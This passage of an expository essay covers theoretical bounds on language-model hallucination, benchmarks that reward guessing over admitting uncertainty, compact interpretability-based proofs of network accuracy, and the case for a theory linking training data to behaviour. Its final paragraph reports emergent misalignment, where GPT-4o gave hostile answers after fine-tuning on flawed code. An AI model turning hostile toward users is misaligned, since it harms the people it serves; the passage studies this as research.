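Suppose a model has no information about someone's birthday and gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. There are 364 wrong dates, so the threshold is 1/364, and every date's probability is just below it. The test therefore rejects the true date along with the false ones, which makes $e$ equal to 1/2. The bound is then $1-1/364$, or 99.7%, and the model's actual error rate is 364/365, also 99.7%.

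A second theorem turns this into a number that one can read off the training data. It assumes arbitrary facts, meaning that the right answer to each question is random and unrelated to the others, as birthdays roughly are. Let $s$ be the share of the $N$ training examples whose question receives an answer only once in the data. With probability at least 99%, any training method produces a model with

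$$\mathrm{err}\ge s-\frac{2}{\min|E_c|}-\frac{35+6\ln N}{\sqrt N}-\delta$$

where $|E_c|$ is the number of wrong answers to question $c$. The model may well remember the facts that it saw once. They matter because of a result from Alan Turing, who showed that the share of items seen once in a sample estimates the probability that the next item will be entirely new. On new questions the model can only guess.

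Kalai and colleagues summarise the theorem this way: if 20% of birthday facts appear once in the training data, we should expect a base model (one that has only been pretrained) to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The exact bound is close to 20% only when there is a lot of data. If $\delta$ is zero, it guarantees an error rate of at least 18% with 100 million examples and about 8% with a million, but it guarantees nothing with 10,000.

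The theorem has a premise about the data that can be checked by counting. Researchers trying to explain generalisation have not yet found a premise like this. The theorem also assumes, more debatably, that the training data contain no errors and that users ask the same kinds of question as appear in those data. Kalai and colleagues expect even higher error rates where these assumptions fail.

The premise about calibration matters most. A model that always answers "I don't know" makes no false statements, but it is badly calibrated if the training text usually gives an answer, and the bound then guarantees nothing. Pretraining tends to keep $\delta$ small because otherwise the model could lower its loss just by scaling the probabilities above the threshold up or down. Later training can make $\delta$ large. Kalai and colleagues therefore say that hallucination is inevitable only for base models.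 They blame its persistence on how developers test models. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine give no credit for "I don't know", so guessing is always the better strategy. They propose stating a penalty in each question. If a wrong answer loses nine points and a right one earns one, a model should answer only when it is more than 90% confident.

Miao and Kearns tested Kalai and Vempala's 2024 version of the theory in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025). They report that the quantities in the bound move together, but that the coefficients vary with the model and the data. They also object that miscalibration depends on the true distribution, which people often can't observe. The later version of the theory partly answers this objection because its $\delta$ concerns a single threshold, and one can estimate it by comparing training examples with the model's own output.

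*Innovation* (2026) identifies another weakness of the 2024 bound. The bound's error term grows with the size of the training corpus, so a large enough corpus makes the bound vacuous unless one adds an assumption about how probability is spread over the unseen statements. The 2025 theorem avoids this by assuming that the facts are arbitrary, which is reasonable for birthdays but not for subjects in which one fact helps to predict another.

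### Proofs about a single network

A theorem can also be about a single trained network whose weights are all known. For a small enough task the proof is trivial, because one can run the network on every possible input and count the mistakes. Finding the largest of four integers between 0 and 63, for example, involves about 16.8 million possible inputs. But a prompt of ten tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 has about $10^{47}$ possibilities, which is too many to check.

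Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, 2024) looked for shorter proofs based on an understanding of how the network works. They trained small transformers to find the largest number in a list. If a network mainly attends to the largest number and copies it to the output, one calculation about its weights can cover many lists. They wrote 102 proof strategies and applied them to 151 networks. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the network, and a more faithful understanding gave tighter bounds.

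The main difficulty was that a trained network never matches its description exactly. It has many small deviations with no apparent pattern, and a proof has to allow for the worst combination of them. These allowances add up until the bound is loose. Later work extended the method to other small networks. In *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues studied networks that had learned to combine rearrangements of five objects. Their proofs guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of the networks, and ran about three times as fast as checking every input. This is real progress, but the task has only 14,400 possible inputs, vastly fewer than a language model has.

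Unlike a generalisation bound, a proof that a network is right on every input in some set holds however often each input occurs, so it still applies when the inputs come from a different source, as long as they stay in that set. However, the proof needs an exact definition of the right answer, which exists for "the largest number in the list" but not for "a harmless reply to a bored user".

### From data to behaviour

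Networks with the same training performance can work differently inside and so behave differently on new inputs. Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) argue in *You Are What You Eat* that testing therefore can't give enough assurance about widely used systems. They conclude that AI alignment, the effort to make systems act as people intend, needs a mathematical account of how structure in the data produces structure in the network, and how the network's structure determines its behaviour on new inputs.

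In the 2025 talk on AI safety, Hoogland supports this by observing that current alignment methods are ordinary training methods with different data. Training a model to predict the next token of internet text gives it general abilities, and training it the same way on examples of helpful answers makes it safer. He adds that one architecture trained on different datasets produces completely different models, whereas different architectures trained on the same data often learn similar representations.

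The experiments on underspecification limit how far this goes. D'Amour and colleagues kept the data and architecture fixed, and their language models still differed widely in how much they relied on gender. Hoogland allows for this. He says the chain from data to behaviour can break at two points, first in the learning process and then in use, where models that behaved identically in training can diverge. He looks to interpretability research to tell such models apart.

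The case for needing such a theory is stronger than the case that present methods can provide it. Hoogland relies on singular learning theory, which still lacks a firm link to SGD and a reliable estimate of the learning coefficient for large language models. Simon and colleagues, who expect a different theory to succeed, call current understanding of deep learning "primitive" and list rigorous foundations for safety work as a goal they have not yet reached.

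A theory that accounted for emergent misalignment would have to derive several results, and no current theory can derive any part of them. It would have to predict that GPT-4o would give hostile answers to questions about boredom and marriage after training on 6,000 pieces of flawed code, and roughly how often. It would have to do this using only the code and a description of the model's earlier training. It would also have to explain why secure code has no such effect, and why mixing in ordinary conversations confines the hostility to questions that resemble the training data.
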